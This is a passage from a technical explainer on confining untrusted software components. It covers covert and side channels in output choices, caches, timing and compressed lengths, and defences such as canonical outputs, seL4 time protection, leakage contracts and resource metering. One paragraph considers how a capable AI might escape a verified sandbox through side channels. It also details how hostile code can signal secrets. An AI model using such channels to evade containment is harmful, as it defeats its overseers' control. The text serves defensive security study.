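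This objection is serious for users who can only test the program, but much less serious for users with a proof. A proof of decrypt(k, encrypt(k, y)) = y covers every input, including the rare one, provided that decrypt is the genuine program. A user without a proof can decrypt every message before sending it and hold back any that doesn't decrypt to the original. So even when nobody has read the code, allowing only one valid output protects the key well if a proof or a check also guarantees that the output is valid.

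Decryption needs the same care. *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, by Armour and Poettering, attacks schemes that earlier work had considered safe because their outputs are unique. It subverts the program that decrypts instead of the one that encrypts. The round-trip contract allows such an attack because, as with decompress, it does not cover malformed input. If decrypt may either accept or reject a message that encrypt never produced, anyone who sends one and sees the reaction can learn up to one bit. A full specification closes this gap by stating which messages decrypt must reject.

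Colombo and Vizár (2025) prove that no encryption scheme alone can withstand an attacker who coordinates algorithm substitution with theft of the key. Unique outputs protect only the messages, so the user still needs a sandbox to keep the component from sending the key out by another route.

### Taking the choice away

The most direct remedy is a contract that allows exactly one output for each input, called the canonical output. For run-length encoding, the contract need only require that every count be at least 1 and that neighbouring pairs have different letters. Each pair must then cover a whole run, so only one file is valid for each x.

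A short trusted program can enforce this stricter contract, so the opaque compressor doesn't have to meet it. Before anyone else sees the file, the program deletes pairs with a count of zero and merges neighbours with the same letter, turning (a,1)(a,2) into (a,3). The merged file depends only on x, so this removes any message the compressor encoded in its choices.

Requiring the canonical file doesn't increase file size with run-length encoding, because the canonical file is also the shortest. With richer formats, a clever compressor can find shorter encodings than a simple one, but it can also use its choice of encoding to hide a message. Requiring the same output as a fixed reference program prevents this but loses the extra savings. Requiring the smallest possible file, with ties broken alphabetically, would keep the savings, but checking that a file is the smallest may be impractically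 slow. A sensible compromise is to let the opaque component pick one of, say, 16 settings for a verified compressor, which then writes the file. The component can still adapt to the data, but it can hide at most 4 bits per file.

Randomized encryption needs a different solution. The host can draw the random number r itself and pass it to the component, and the contract can require one particular output for each combination of key, text and r. The host must not supply a second number if the call fails. Otherwise the component could keep failing until it received a number whose output happened to carry the hidden message.

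If the component has to draw its own random numbers, another program can randomise its output again. Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced such programs in 2015 under the name of reverse firewalls. An ordinary firewall protects a computer from the network, whereas a reverse firewall protects the user from their own computer. In ElGamal encryption, for example, the public key consists of two numbers g and h, and the component encrypts a text m by choosing a random number r and returning

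(gʳ, m · hʳ)

The firewall chooses its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m · hʳ⁺ˢ)

This is another valid encryption of m. The exponents wrap around to zero at some number q, like hours on a clock. If s is equally likely to be any of the q values, so is r + s, whichever r the component chose, so an outsider learns nothing from the component's choice of r. The firewall uses only the public key, so the user can add it without trusting it with any secrets. However, it can't check whether the component encrypted the right text, and it works only for schemes whose outputs a program can randomise again this way.

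The table gives the capacity of several such choices, with a remedy for each.

| Choice that the contract leaves open | Most it can carry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How to split a run of 1,001 equal letters | 1,000 bits | Merge neighbouring pairs |
| The order of 100 files in an archive | About 525 bits | Sort the files by name |
| A 128-bit random number in an encrypted message | 128 bits | Supply the number from outside |
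| Which of 16 compression settings to use | 4 bits | Fix the setting, or accept the leak |
| Whether to accept a malformed file | 1 bit | Specify which files are valid |

Removing choices doesn't help if the specification itself requires a leak. Suppose an archive service numbers all customers' files in a single sequence. A customer whose successive files are numbered 17 and 25 knows that other customers stored seven files in between. Every correct implementation reveals this, because the specification determines the numbers. *Nickel*, by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, describes a tool for finding such channels. The developer states which flows of information are permitted, and the solver Z3 checks both the interface specification and the implementation against that policy. The archive service's leak can be fixed by changing the interface, for instance by giving each customer a separate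 sequence.

### How seL4 keeps programs from passing secrets

The seL4 kernel is the best-known large program for which researchers have proved noninterference. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2013) that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code keep programs in different partitions from learning each other's secrets. A partition is a group of programs with its own memory. The user writes a policy listing which partitions may send information to which others, and the theorem rules out all other flows through the channels in the model. The proof assumes that every program is malicious, knows the kernel's code and cooperates with the others, so it is well suited to opaque components from a hostile author.

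The team wanted to prove secrecy for the kernel's abstract specification and let refinement carry it over to the C code, which they estimated would take about a tenth of the effort of proving it on the code directly. Because of the refinement paradox, they needed a form of noninterference that refinement preserves. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2012) explains that such a definition has to exclude all nondeterminism visible to a partition.

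The existing specification failed this test. In some places it left a choice open, and the C code made that choice using data that the specification didn't mention. A program that could see the result might have learned something about another partition's secret. In the attempted proof, each such place showed up as a potential covert channel, and the team added detail to the specification until it determined the result. They made the existing specification extensible rather than write a separate deterministic one, which would have duplicated about 98% of it, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*. They left open the choices whose results no program could see, since these can't carry a message.

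Removing the nondeterminism took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, almost as much as the secrecy proofs, which took 26 and came to 27,756 lines. The specification needed this work even though it was already precise enough for a full correctness proof. A specification written with secrecy in mind from the start should need less.

The proof also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object, such as a piece of memory, when a program gives up the last capability for it. A program that gives up its own capability may notice whether the object disappeared, and so learn whether another partition still held one. To prevent this, the team stores an extra copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a place that no partition can reach, so no partition ever holds the last one. The kernel's original scheduler leaked information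 through its choice of which program to run next, so the team added one that switches between partitions on a fixed timetable. Device interrupts also carried information across partitions, and the theorem applies only to systems that turn them off.

Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the hardware model omits some channels, including timing. Murray and colleagues gave another example in 2013. If someone adapted seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and the kernel didn't clear them when switching partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next. The proof might still succeed despite this channel.

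Researchers have since extended the secrecy proof to other processors, including RISC-V in 2021. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* (2026) reports that the verification company Proofcraft has done the same for Arm's 64-bit processors, where earlier proofs already covered correctness and unauthorised changes to data. One difficulty was that the proofs had to cover virtual processors and floating-point units for the first time, and their contents can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs (Barry, 2026). Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to show that this does not leak information.

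Code that the proofs don't cover remains a weak point. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes a 2026 release with security-relevant changes after an audit of that code. Anthropic had reported some of the problems.

The theorem covers which partitions can communicate, but doesn't limit what they send over a permitted channel. If the policy lets the run-length compressor send files to the network, the compressor can hide 1,000 bits in a run of 1,001 letters. But the user can put the trusted merging program in its own partition and let the compressor send files only to that partition. The kernel then ensures that every file passes through the merging program before reaching the network.

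## Timing, caches and output length

Even a compressor with canonical output can leak secrets through its running time. A trace doesn't record that one call took 3 milliseconds and another took 5, so a theorem about traces doesn't limit what someone can learn from the difference.

Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data without letting the program pass the data on. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use, and another program working with it on the same computer could read the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson called such a path a covert channel.

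In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that programs written without malicious intent can also leak secrets through timing. Many cryptographic programs raise a number to a secret power by going through the power's binary digits. They square once for every digit, and multiply once more if the digit is 1. If each operation takes a microsecond, the power 1011 takes 7 microseconds and 1000 takes 5. A single measurement reveals little more than the number of ones, but Kocher timed many operations on different inputs and worked out the digits one by one.

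### What the length of a compressed file reveals

Encryption hides what a message contains, but usually not how long it is. If a program compresses a message before encrypting it, the length depends on the content. Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong exploited this in 2012 in an attack called CRIME, which recovered the secret tokens that keep users logged in to websites. The attacker makes the victim's browser send requests containing text the attacker chose. The browser adds the token, compresses everything together and encrypts it, and the attacker observes the lengths of the encrypted requests on the network.

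Suppose the compressor writes each character as one byte and replaces a repeated passage with a two-byte reference to the earlier copy. The secret part of the request is token=7391, and the attacker puts a guess at the first digit in front of it:

| Attacker's text | Compressed form of the secret part | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| token=4 | reference to "token=", then 7391 | 7 + 2 + 4 = 13 bytes |
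| token=7 | reference to "token=7", then 391 | 7 + 2 + 3 = 12 bytes |

The shorter message confirms the first digit, and the attacker moves on to the second. A token of 16 hexadecimal digits takes at most 16 × 16 = 256 guesses this way, compared with up to 16¹⁶, or about 18 quintillion, if the attacker has to guess the whole token at once. Real attacks need more requests, because a correct guess can save just a fraction of a byte in real compression formats and some encryption methods round lengths up.

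The compressor in this example meets the round-trip contract, and its output depends only on its input. No rewrite could stop its output length from revealing information about the content unless it also stopped compressing. If all files of n bytes compressed to the same length m, there would have to be at least as many files of m bytes as of n bytes, so m could not be smaller than n.

The system around the compressor has to prevent the leak. Browsers stopped compressing encrypted connections in this way, and an archive can compress secrets separately from text that outsiders supply. A trusted program can also pad each compressed file before encryption. If files are at most 1 MiB and the program rounds their lengths up to a multiple of 64 KiB, an observer sees one of 16 lengths and learns at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

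Padding matters more if the compressor is hostile. A compressor that may return output of any length up to 1 MiB can choose among about a million lengths, which lets it send about 20 bits per file to an accomplice who has no decryption key. The same padding reduces this to at most 4 bits.

### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes side channels, where a victim leaks unwittingly, from covert channels in the narrow sense, where sender and receiver cooperate. A cooperating sender can repeat its message, correct errors and choose the clearest signal, so a covert channel is the worst case for how much data leaks. Kocher's victims leaked unwittingly, but an opaque component from a hostile author may be a cooperating sender.

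The counting bound from hidden messages also applies to a call's running time. If a call can last up to a second and the observer can tell microseconds apart, there are a million possible durations, which can carry about 20 bits. The host can remove this channel by waiting until a fixed time T to release the result, however early the compressor finished. If the compressor isn't done by then, the host stops it and stores the original file. Padding and encryption have to hide this fallback, or the compressor can still send up to one bit per call by missing the deadline.

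With a single release time, every call takes as long as the slowest one the host allows. Ten possible release times would let short calls return sooner, but each call could then leak up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits through its timing.

Taking away the compressor's clock doesn't help, because only the receiver needs one. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny receivers access to real time except in extremely constrained settings. Programs that share the processor with the compressor while it runs can also detect its effect on their own speed. A fixed release time doesn't prevent this, so the host has to separate those programs from the compressor.

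### The constant-time condition

Fixed release times are too slow for an encryption routine that a server calls thousands of times a second. Cryptographers instead write such routines so that the secret doesn't affect their timing. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the usual rules. The code must not branch on a secret, use one to choose a memory address, or pass one to an instruction whose duration depends on its operands.

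For a run t, let leak(t) be the list of all branch decisions, memory addresses and operands of variable-time instructions, in order. As before, pub(t) stands for the inputs that the observer may know. A program is constant-time if

```
for all runs t and u,
    if pub(t) = pub(u) then leak(t) = leak(u)
```

This is noninterference with leak(t) as the observer's view. The name is slightly misleading, since the program may take longer on a longer message, provided the secret does not affect leak(t).

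Suppose a secret bit b decides whether the result r should be x or y. There are two ways to write this:

```
(1)   if b = 1:  r := x      otherwise:  r := y
(2)   r := b·x + (1 − b)·y
```

Version 1 branches on b, so two runs with different values of b have different leak lists. Version 2 performs the same operations either way. It is constant-time if multiplication always takes the same time, but as Reineke points out, some processors multiply by zero faster.

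In principle, a user could demand a proof of this condition even from a hostile author, and the proof would hold for whatever code the author delivered. But few components can meet the condition. A compressor, for example, has to look for repetitions in its input, and it would be very slow if it did the same work for every file of a given length. A hostile author would also look for timing effects that the leak list omits.

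### Why compilers break it

A compiler may detect that b can only be 0 or 1 and turn version 2 back into version 1 if it estimates that the branch will be faster. Both versions give the same results for every input, so this is a correct translation by the usual standard. Even CompCert's original theorem would permit it, because that theorem covers what a program outputs, not which branches it takes.

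According to *Formalization of security* (2026), mainstream compilers are well known to break constant-time code, mostly by adding branches. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledges this problem for libcrux, a cryptographic library with many formally verified parts. Its developers follow careful coding practices but prove nothing about side channels in the compiled program.

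In 2020 Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues published a proof that a version of CompCert preserves the constant-time property, meaning that it compiles constant-time C programs to constant-time machine code. *Formalization of security* calls the changes to the compiler slight and says that, perhaps surprisingly, existing verified compilers mostly preserve the property already. *SECOMP* (2024) notes that researchers have proved the same for Jasmin, a language and compiler for cryptographic code.

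One way to prove preservation is to find a function F that calculates the machine code's leak list from the source program's:

leak(machine run) = F(leak(source run))

If two source runs have equal leak lists, F gives equal leak lists for the machine code too, because F doesn't take the secret as an input. A compiler may therefore add, remove or reorder branches as long as these changes don't depend on secrets.

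*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports how much work this took for the compiler of Bedrock2, a small low-level language. Three of the six compiler passes needed few changes because they don't change the leak list. For the other three, the researchers had to write out F. In total, they added about 1,900 lines to an existing 9,700-line proof. One person adapted the proof in 38 weeks, working 18 hours a week. That effort is modest for a verified compiler, but GCC and Clang have no correctness proof to extend.

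### Spectre and leakage contracts

The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that constant-time programs could leak even when the compiler had done nothing wrong. Reineke gives a variant of this example:

```
if i < size of A:
    y := A[i]
    z := B[y]
```

A modern processor predicts the result of the test, continues on that basis, and undoes the work if the prediction was wrong. If an attacker supplies an i beyond the end of A, the processor may briefly read a secret stored there and use it as a position in B. Undoing the work restores the registers and memory but not the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The part of B left in the cache depends on the secret, and the attacker can identify that part by timing later accesses.

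The program is safe by the old rules because officially it never reads past the end of A. A hostile component could use the same trick to read the memory of a host whose sandbox relies on bounds tests.

*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposes contracts between software and hardware that specify what a processor may leak. The contracts cover honest programs that compute on secrets and malicious programs in a sandbox, where everything outside the sandbox counts as secret.

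In Reineke's version, a leakage contract lists what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of every memory access. Running a program one instruction at a time and recording this information produces a contract trace. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs with the same contract trace look the same to the attacker, provided the caches and other hidden parts of the processor started in the same state.

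A processor might take one clock cycle to divide by 0 or 1, and 32 cycles to divide by any other number. It would satisfy a contract under which every division reveals its divisor, but violate one under which a division reveals only the number being divided. Under the second contract, dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 have the same contract trace, but they take 1 and 32 cycles.

Programmers and chip designers can now do their proofs separately:

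1. The programmer proves that changing the secret doesn't change the contract trace.
2. The chip designer proves that runs with equal contract traces look the same to the attacker.
3. So changing the secret doesn't change what the attacker sees.

Chip designers have made less progress on their half. Reineke lists proofs for three small open-source processors, including Ibex, whose correctness proof did not cover timing. The method in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) has also worked for a simple processor that executes instructions out of order. *Granite* (2026) proposes a modular way to build such proofs.

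Nobody has verified a complex commercial processor in this way. The designs are secret, and Reineke doubts that even the companies could scale current methods to them. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time for all data, but these don't rule out differences caused by incorrect speculation. Outsiders can only test the processors, by generating programs with pairs of inputs that have equal contract traces and looking for pairs on which the hardware behaves differently. These tests have exposed several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, which is good evidence that the obvious contracts are false for the chips most people use.

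### Time protection in seL4

Leakage contracts help a programmer who wants to keep a secret, but they don't stop a hostile compressor from signalling through the cache to another program, the receiver, on the same machine. The receiver first fills the cache with its own data. The compressor then runs and uses only some parts of the cache, which pushes out some of the receiver's data. The receiver then times its own accesses, and the slow ones show which parts the compressor used.

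Since the seL4 secrecy proof leaves timing out, Ge and colleagues added what they call time protection, the equivalent for timing of the memory protection that operating systems already have. When the kernel switches from one partition to another, it does the following:

- It clears the caches and other hidden state inside the processor core.
- It waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition, because clearing takes longer if the previous program changed more data.
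- It blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions.

The larger caches would take too long to clear, so the kernel divides them between partitions. The address of a page of memory determines which part of such a cache, called a colour, can hold it. A cache of size S with w places per set has S/(w × P) colours, where P is the page size. The Arm chip in the experiments has a 1 MiB cache with 16 places per set and uses 4 KiB pages, which gives 16 colours. The kernel gives each partition pages of its own colours, so partitions can't push each other's data out of the cache.

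The kernel also needs dividing. When Ge and colleagues first coloured only the programs' memory, a sender could still signal by making different system calls, which brought different parts of the kernel's code into the cache. A receiver on the same core picked up 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about two thirds of a second. Giving each partition its own copy of the kernel cut the leak to 0.0006 bits every 2 milliseconds.

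The table gives measurements for other channels in thousandths of a bit per signal. Measurement noise alone can make a closed channel look slightly open, and the last column gives the highest value that noise would explain.

| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Explained by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, address-translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
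| x86, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, time needed to clear the caches | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

Only the second-level cache on x86 clearly still leaks. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it, because turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4. They treat anything below one thousandth of a bit as closed or negligible. That threshold is reasonable for accidental leaks but more doubtful for a component that deliberately signals all day. The 0.0006 bits left in the kernel channel are above the noise limit of 0.0001. If that leak is real, it carries 0.3 bits per second, enough to send a key in about 14 minutes.

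Time protection adds little overhead. Switching partitions took about 30 microseconds on x86 instead of less than one, but this happens only every 10 milliseconds or so. In tests with half the cache and a fixed switching time, programs ran between 5.5% slower and 2% faster. Some sped up because other programs could no longer evict their data from the cache.

These results assume that partitions take turns, either on a single core or on all cores at once. If two run at the same time, they can signal to each other through their use of the memory bus, and Ge and colleagues think current hardware probably can't prevent that. For public clouds, where customers' programs run side by side and can reach the outside world, Ge and colleagues aim only to stop side channels, so a hostile component there remains unconfined.

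### What the hardware must provide

An operating system can only protect against hidden state that it can divide or reset. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm chips in the early studies lacked instructions to reset much of the state inside a core. The x86 chip could not clear its first-level cache without clearing all the others, and none of the chips had built-in support for waiting until a fixed time.

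Wistoff and Schneider (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added the missing instruction, fence.t, to a simple open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction resets all hidden state in the core and makes the switching time independent of what ran before. It slowed the processor by about 2% and needed negligible extra hardware. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, closed the channels in a faster out-of-order processor with a slowdown of 1%. The main obstacle is therefore getting manufacturers of mainstream chips to offer the instruction, rather than performance.

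### Proving time protection

Measurements can miss a timing channel that nobody thought to test. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein and Toby Murray argued that the absence of such channels could be proved for hardware that provides what the proof requires. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues found a way to do most of the proof without calculating any times.

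They couldn't remove all nondeterminism from the specification, as the earlier seL4 secrecy proof had done, because manufacturers don't disclose how their chips order memory accesses. Instead they used the set TA of all addresses that the kernel might touch while a partition is running. The proof allows any sequence of accesses within TA, and requires that

TA ⊆ addresses belonging to the running partition

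If a sequence touches only addresses in its own partition (apart from a little shared kernel data), it cannot affect another partition's share of the large caches. Clearing the core removes what the sequence left there, and waiting hides how long the clearing took. The condition still holds after refinement, since code that touches fewer addresses than predicted in the specification also satisfies it.

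The attempt exposed a mistake in the 2018 design, in which the kernel loaded all its shared data into the cache at every switch to put that data into a known state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary accesses can guarantee a known state unless one knows how the chip decides what to evict. They now believe that the kernel can avoid the problem by reducing the shared data to public information and always reading it in the same order.

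Their theorem, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle, shows that partitions can't signal through the hidden state if the kernel obeys the address condition and switches partitions correctly, and the hardware meets a list of requirements. It also assumes a single core and partitions that never communicate. Showing that seL4's code meets the conditions is a separate project, which stopped when funding ran out and resumed in 2025, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*.

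Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that tracking the touched addresses had broken more than 685 steps in existing seL4 proofs, so the team switched to a fixed set of addresses for each partition. As of September 2026, the proof for the abstract model was still in progress, and the proof for the C code was still to come.

The compressor must send out its output to be useful, so the archive also needs a one-way channel from the compressor to the program that encrypts its files. Shared memory would let the receiver signal back, because its reads can push the sender's data out of the cache. Copying the data between separate memory areas prevents this but adds roughly 19–34% overhead per page. The team is now building on a RISC-V platform whose largest cache has partitions that the kernel can clear one at a time.

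### One layer, or a larger model?

Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, sees proof as one layer of defence among several. A proof closes the gap between the code and its specification, which leaves an attacker with side channels and the gap between the specification and the world. Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily capable AI could probably still escape a formally verified box through side channels, but that hardened software would make it harder for an AI to take over.

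Heiser, Reineke and their colleagues treat a side channel as something missing from the model, and add it. This has worked repeatedly. Timing was once outside every proof, and there are now theorems about it for compilers, processors and kernels. Reineke also mentions a proof that bounds what Ibex reveals through its power consumption. Proofs can therefore cover side channels in principle.

But each extension rests on a new claim about the hardware, and Spectre showed how such a claim can fail. Programs leaked even though the proofs that they were constant-time remained valid. A proof about the processor's design can support the claim, but by late 2026 researchers had managed this only for small processors. Buckley and colleagues also leave out heat, sound and electromagnetic radiation, which an attacker can usually measure only from nearby. Dougherty's description is therefore more accurate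 for now for anyone using a commercial processor.

A user who has to run a hostile compressor on such a processor can still dedicate a whole computer to it, so that it shares no cache with other programs. A second, trusted computer then collects the files, pads them to a standard size and sends them on at fixed times. With this setup, the user doesn't have to wait for the seL4 proof.

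## Time, memory and other resources

A compressor that leaks nothing can still run forever or use up all the computer's memory. Many correctness proofs don't rule this out. Partial correctness means only that if a call returns, its result is right, so an endless loop is partially correct for any contract. Total correctness also requires every call to return. Endless loops also occur by accident. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, 2026) lists one in a zlib checksum function among the vulnerabilities that auditors found.

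Total correctness still doesn't limit running time. Suppose the author of compress adds a loop that counts to 2⁶⁵ and does nothing else. It's easy to prove that the loop ends, since every pass brings the counter closer to 2⁶⁵. At a billion passes per second, it ends after about 1,170 years. To exclude such a loop, the contract must include a bound on the number of steps, usually one that depends on input size.

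Programs with the same proved behaviour can differ enormously in speed. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications, and an AI model writes the code and the proofs. A function's specification must allow exactly one output for each input. Two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, implemented the same compressor specification. On a 4 MB text, Claude's first version took 0.91 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra's crashed because it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. After a round of optimisation, Claude's took 0.63 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 25.6. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's first solver took 0.65 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra's was still running when the researchers stopped it after 15 minutes. All these programs had machine-checked proofs that they terminate and produce correct output.

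### Inputs that make a program slow

Quicksort is a common sorting method. It picks one item as the pivot, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and sorts each side in the same way. Suppose it always picks the first item. If the list is already sorted, nothing is smaller than the pivot, so each round removes only one item. A list of n items then takes

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons

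The table compares this with merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, for n = 1,000,000:

| Method and input | Comparisons | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, random order | About 25 million on average | 0.025 seconds |
| Quicksort, already sorted | 499,999,500,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Merge sort, any order | At most about 19 million | 0.019 seconds |

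Both sorting methods meet the contract, which requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input. *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, part of a guide to secure programming, recommends choosing algorithms by their worst case, which here favours merge sort.

*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes how chosen inputs can slow down hash tables, which many programs use to look things up. A hash table calculates a number from each item and keeps items with the same number in one list, which is normally short. Crosby and Wallach used about an hour of computing time to find strings that the programming language Perl would put in the same list. Inserting 90,000 of them took 6,506 seconds, compared with under 2 seconds in a version of Perl that calculated the numbers differently. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches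 a network for intruders. Sending it 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, made it miss 71% of its traffic, so a second attack could have gone unnoticed.

A hash table can guard against deliberate collisions by computing its hash values with a random key, chosen when the program starts, so that outsiders can't predict which items will collide. Quicksort can similarly pick its pivots at random. This randomness protects a program from hostile users, but not from a hostile author, who can write code that ignores the key for certain inputs.

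AI models also write code with slow cases by accident. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that about a third of the regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in a collection of ChatGPT's code were open to slow-input attacks. That is probably an overcount, since many of the patterns may never be used on untrusted text. *ShadowProbe* (2026) has language models write generators for inputs of increasing size, then measures how quickly the running time grows. This is a sensible test for accidental slow cases, but a hostile author can make the slow inputs as rare as the 16-byte trigger.

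For a decompressor, the correct output itself can be the problem. In zlib's format, a reference to an earlier passage copies up to 258 bytes and takes at least 2 bits, so a file can expand by a factor of up to

258 × 8 / 2 = 1,032

A 10 MB file can therefore unpack to about 10 GB. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a 2026 vulnerability in cowlib, a networking library that unpacked strangers' data without limiting the output. (The entry says that a few kilobytes can become gigabytes, but at its own ratio of about 1024:1 that would take a few megabytes.)

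A faster algorithm can't fix this, because the format requires all 10 GB. The interface has to change so that the caller supplies a limit and decompress can return "too large". The program also shouldn't rely on the sizes stated in a file. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gave a size of several exabytes. The archive reader around the verified zlib code had no specification, and it crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

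### Proving a bound

To prove a bound on resource use, one first adds resource use to the mathematical model of the program. The model assigns an amount to every operation, and a trace records the total along with the result. "The total is at most b(n) for inputs of length n" is then a trace property, so a refinement proof can cover it.

The run-length compressor is a simple case. Its loop makes one pass for each of the n letters. Suppose the test for an empty `rest` costs 1 and a pass costs at most 6. The program makes one more test at the end, so

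cost ≤ n × (1 + 6) + 1 = 7n + 1

But is 6 really enough for every pass? The compressor keeps `out` in an array. When the array is full, the program reserves one twice as large and copies everything across, which can cost a million units in a single pass. Amortised analysis handles this by letting cheap operations save up for expensive ones. The savings, called the potential, are

Φ = 2 × (places used) − (places in the array)

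There are two cases when the program adds a pair:

- If there is room, adding the pair costs 1, and Φ rises by 2. The sum is 3.
- If all k places are full, copying k pairs and adding one costs k + 1. Φ falls from k to 2(k + 1) − 2k = 2. The sum is (k + 1) + (2 − k) = 3.

Φ starts at zero and never becomes negative, so adding n pairs takes at most 3n units of work in total. In the proof, we can therefore count 3 units for each new pair, even though some take far more.

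Time credits put the same reasoning into a contract. The caller must supply a specified number of credits, and each operation uses some up. The program can store unused credits alongside the array to cover later copying, but it can't duplicate them under the rules of the logic, so it can't take more steps than the supplied credits cover. According to *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026), Atkey built amortised analysis into separation logic, a logic for reasoning about programs that change memory.

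*Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml* (Hoffmann, Das and Weng, 2016) presents Resource Aware ML, a system that automates the search for such potentials. It gives each data structure a potential with unknown coefficients, turns the program's steps into linear inequalities, and uses a standard solver to find coefficients that satisfy them. The system found bounds for 47 of the 51 main functions in OCaml's list library. For quicksort on a list of K items, it found a bound of about 13K² + 22K steps, or 13 trillion for a million items. The analysis finds bounds without identifying which inputs are slow, so a hostile author can't prove a tighter bound by hiding those inputs.

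However, the system's bounds are polynomials, so it can't express the n log n bound that distinguishes merge sort from quicksort. No tool can find a bound for every program that has one, because a bound on the number of steps proves termination, and termination is undecidable in general. For an opaque component, it makes more sense to require the component's author to deliver the bound and its proof.

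*CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a compiler plugin that works partly this way. The plugin rejects functions marked as real-time if it can't bound them. For simpler functions, it also produces a certificate that a small checker, proved correct in Lean, can verify. It bounded 616 of 786 functions in a signal-processing library, given assumed input ranges. On 553 programs from a competition for such tools, it certified 147, while an existing tool bounded 288 without certificates. The plugin's bounds can be very loose. A merge sort of 256 items gets a bound of 3,148,271 units because the plugin counts each of the 511 calls as if it merged the full list.

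AI models may be able to find tighter proofs. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5.5 designed evolutionary algorithms, which search by random variation and selection, and proved bounds on their running time in Lean. A program generator can also take the bound as part of its task, as in *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019), which compares two versions of a function on inputs of sizes m and n. One makes up to 2m + nm recursive calls and the other up to m + n. If both sizes are a million, the first makes up to about a trillion calls and the second up to two million.

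### From steps to seconds

Converting a bound on steps into a bound on time requires a model of the hardware. Worst-case execution time analysis looks for the slowest path through the machine code, using an upper limit on how long each instruction takes. It starts from machine code to avoid assumptions about the compiler, as Trustworthy Systems' *WCET* explains.

Blackham, Shi and colleagues (2011), in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, analysed seL4's worst-case execution time, the first complete analysis of its kind for a kernel with memory protection. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS*, later determined all the kernel's loop bounds automatically. seL4 has since lost its timing guarantees, though it kept its correctness proof. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*,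 report that the analysis tool lost its maintainers, Arm stopped publishing instruction times for a while, and the kernel changed.

Sillitoe and colleagues are rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V. So far they have used placeholder values, such as 1 cycle for data in the nearest cache, 100 cycles for data in main memory, and 10 passes for every loop. With these values, the slowest system call takes 730,000 instructions and 21 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds at 1 GHz. The fast route for a common type of message takes 660 instructions and 19,000 cycles. Both average about 29 cycles per instruction, which could change a lot with real latencies.

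To replace the placeholders, the team simulates each part of an open-source processor to find its longest observed delay, then uses a model checker to prove that no input takes longer. They expect to finish in early 2027. A few of the kernel's loops will still have no fixed bound, because they go through structures whose size depends on the system's configuration. These loops need a bound that depends on the configuration, or extra points at which the kernel can pause.

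### Metering and stopping

A host can also give each call an allowance and stop it when the allowance runs out. This requires no proof and no cooperation from the author. For a compressor in WebAssembly, it works as follows:

1. The host sets a limit on memory. Writing `32 512` instead of `32` in the module's memory line lets it grow from 2 MiB to at most 32 MiB.
2. The host gives the call F units of fuel, and the runtime subtracts some for each instruction.
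3. If the fuel runs out, the runtime stops the call. The host discards the module's memory and stores the original file.

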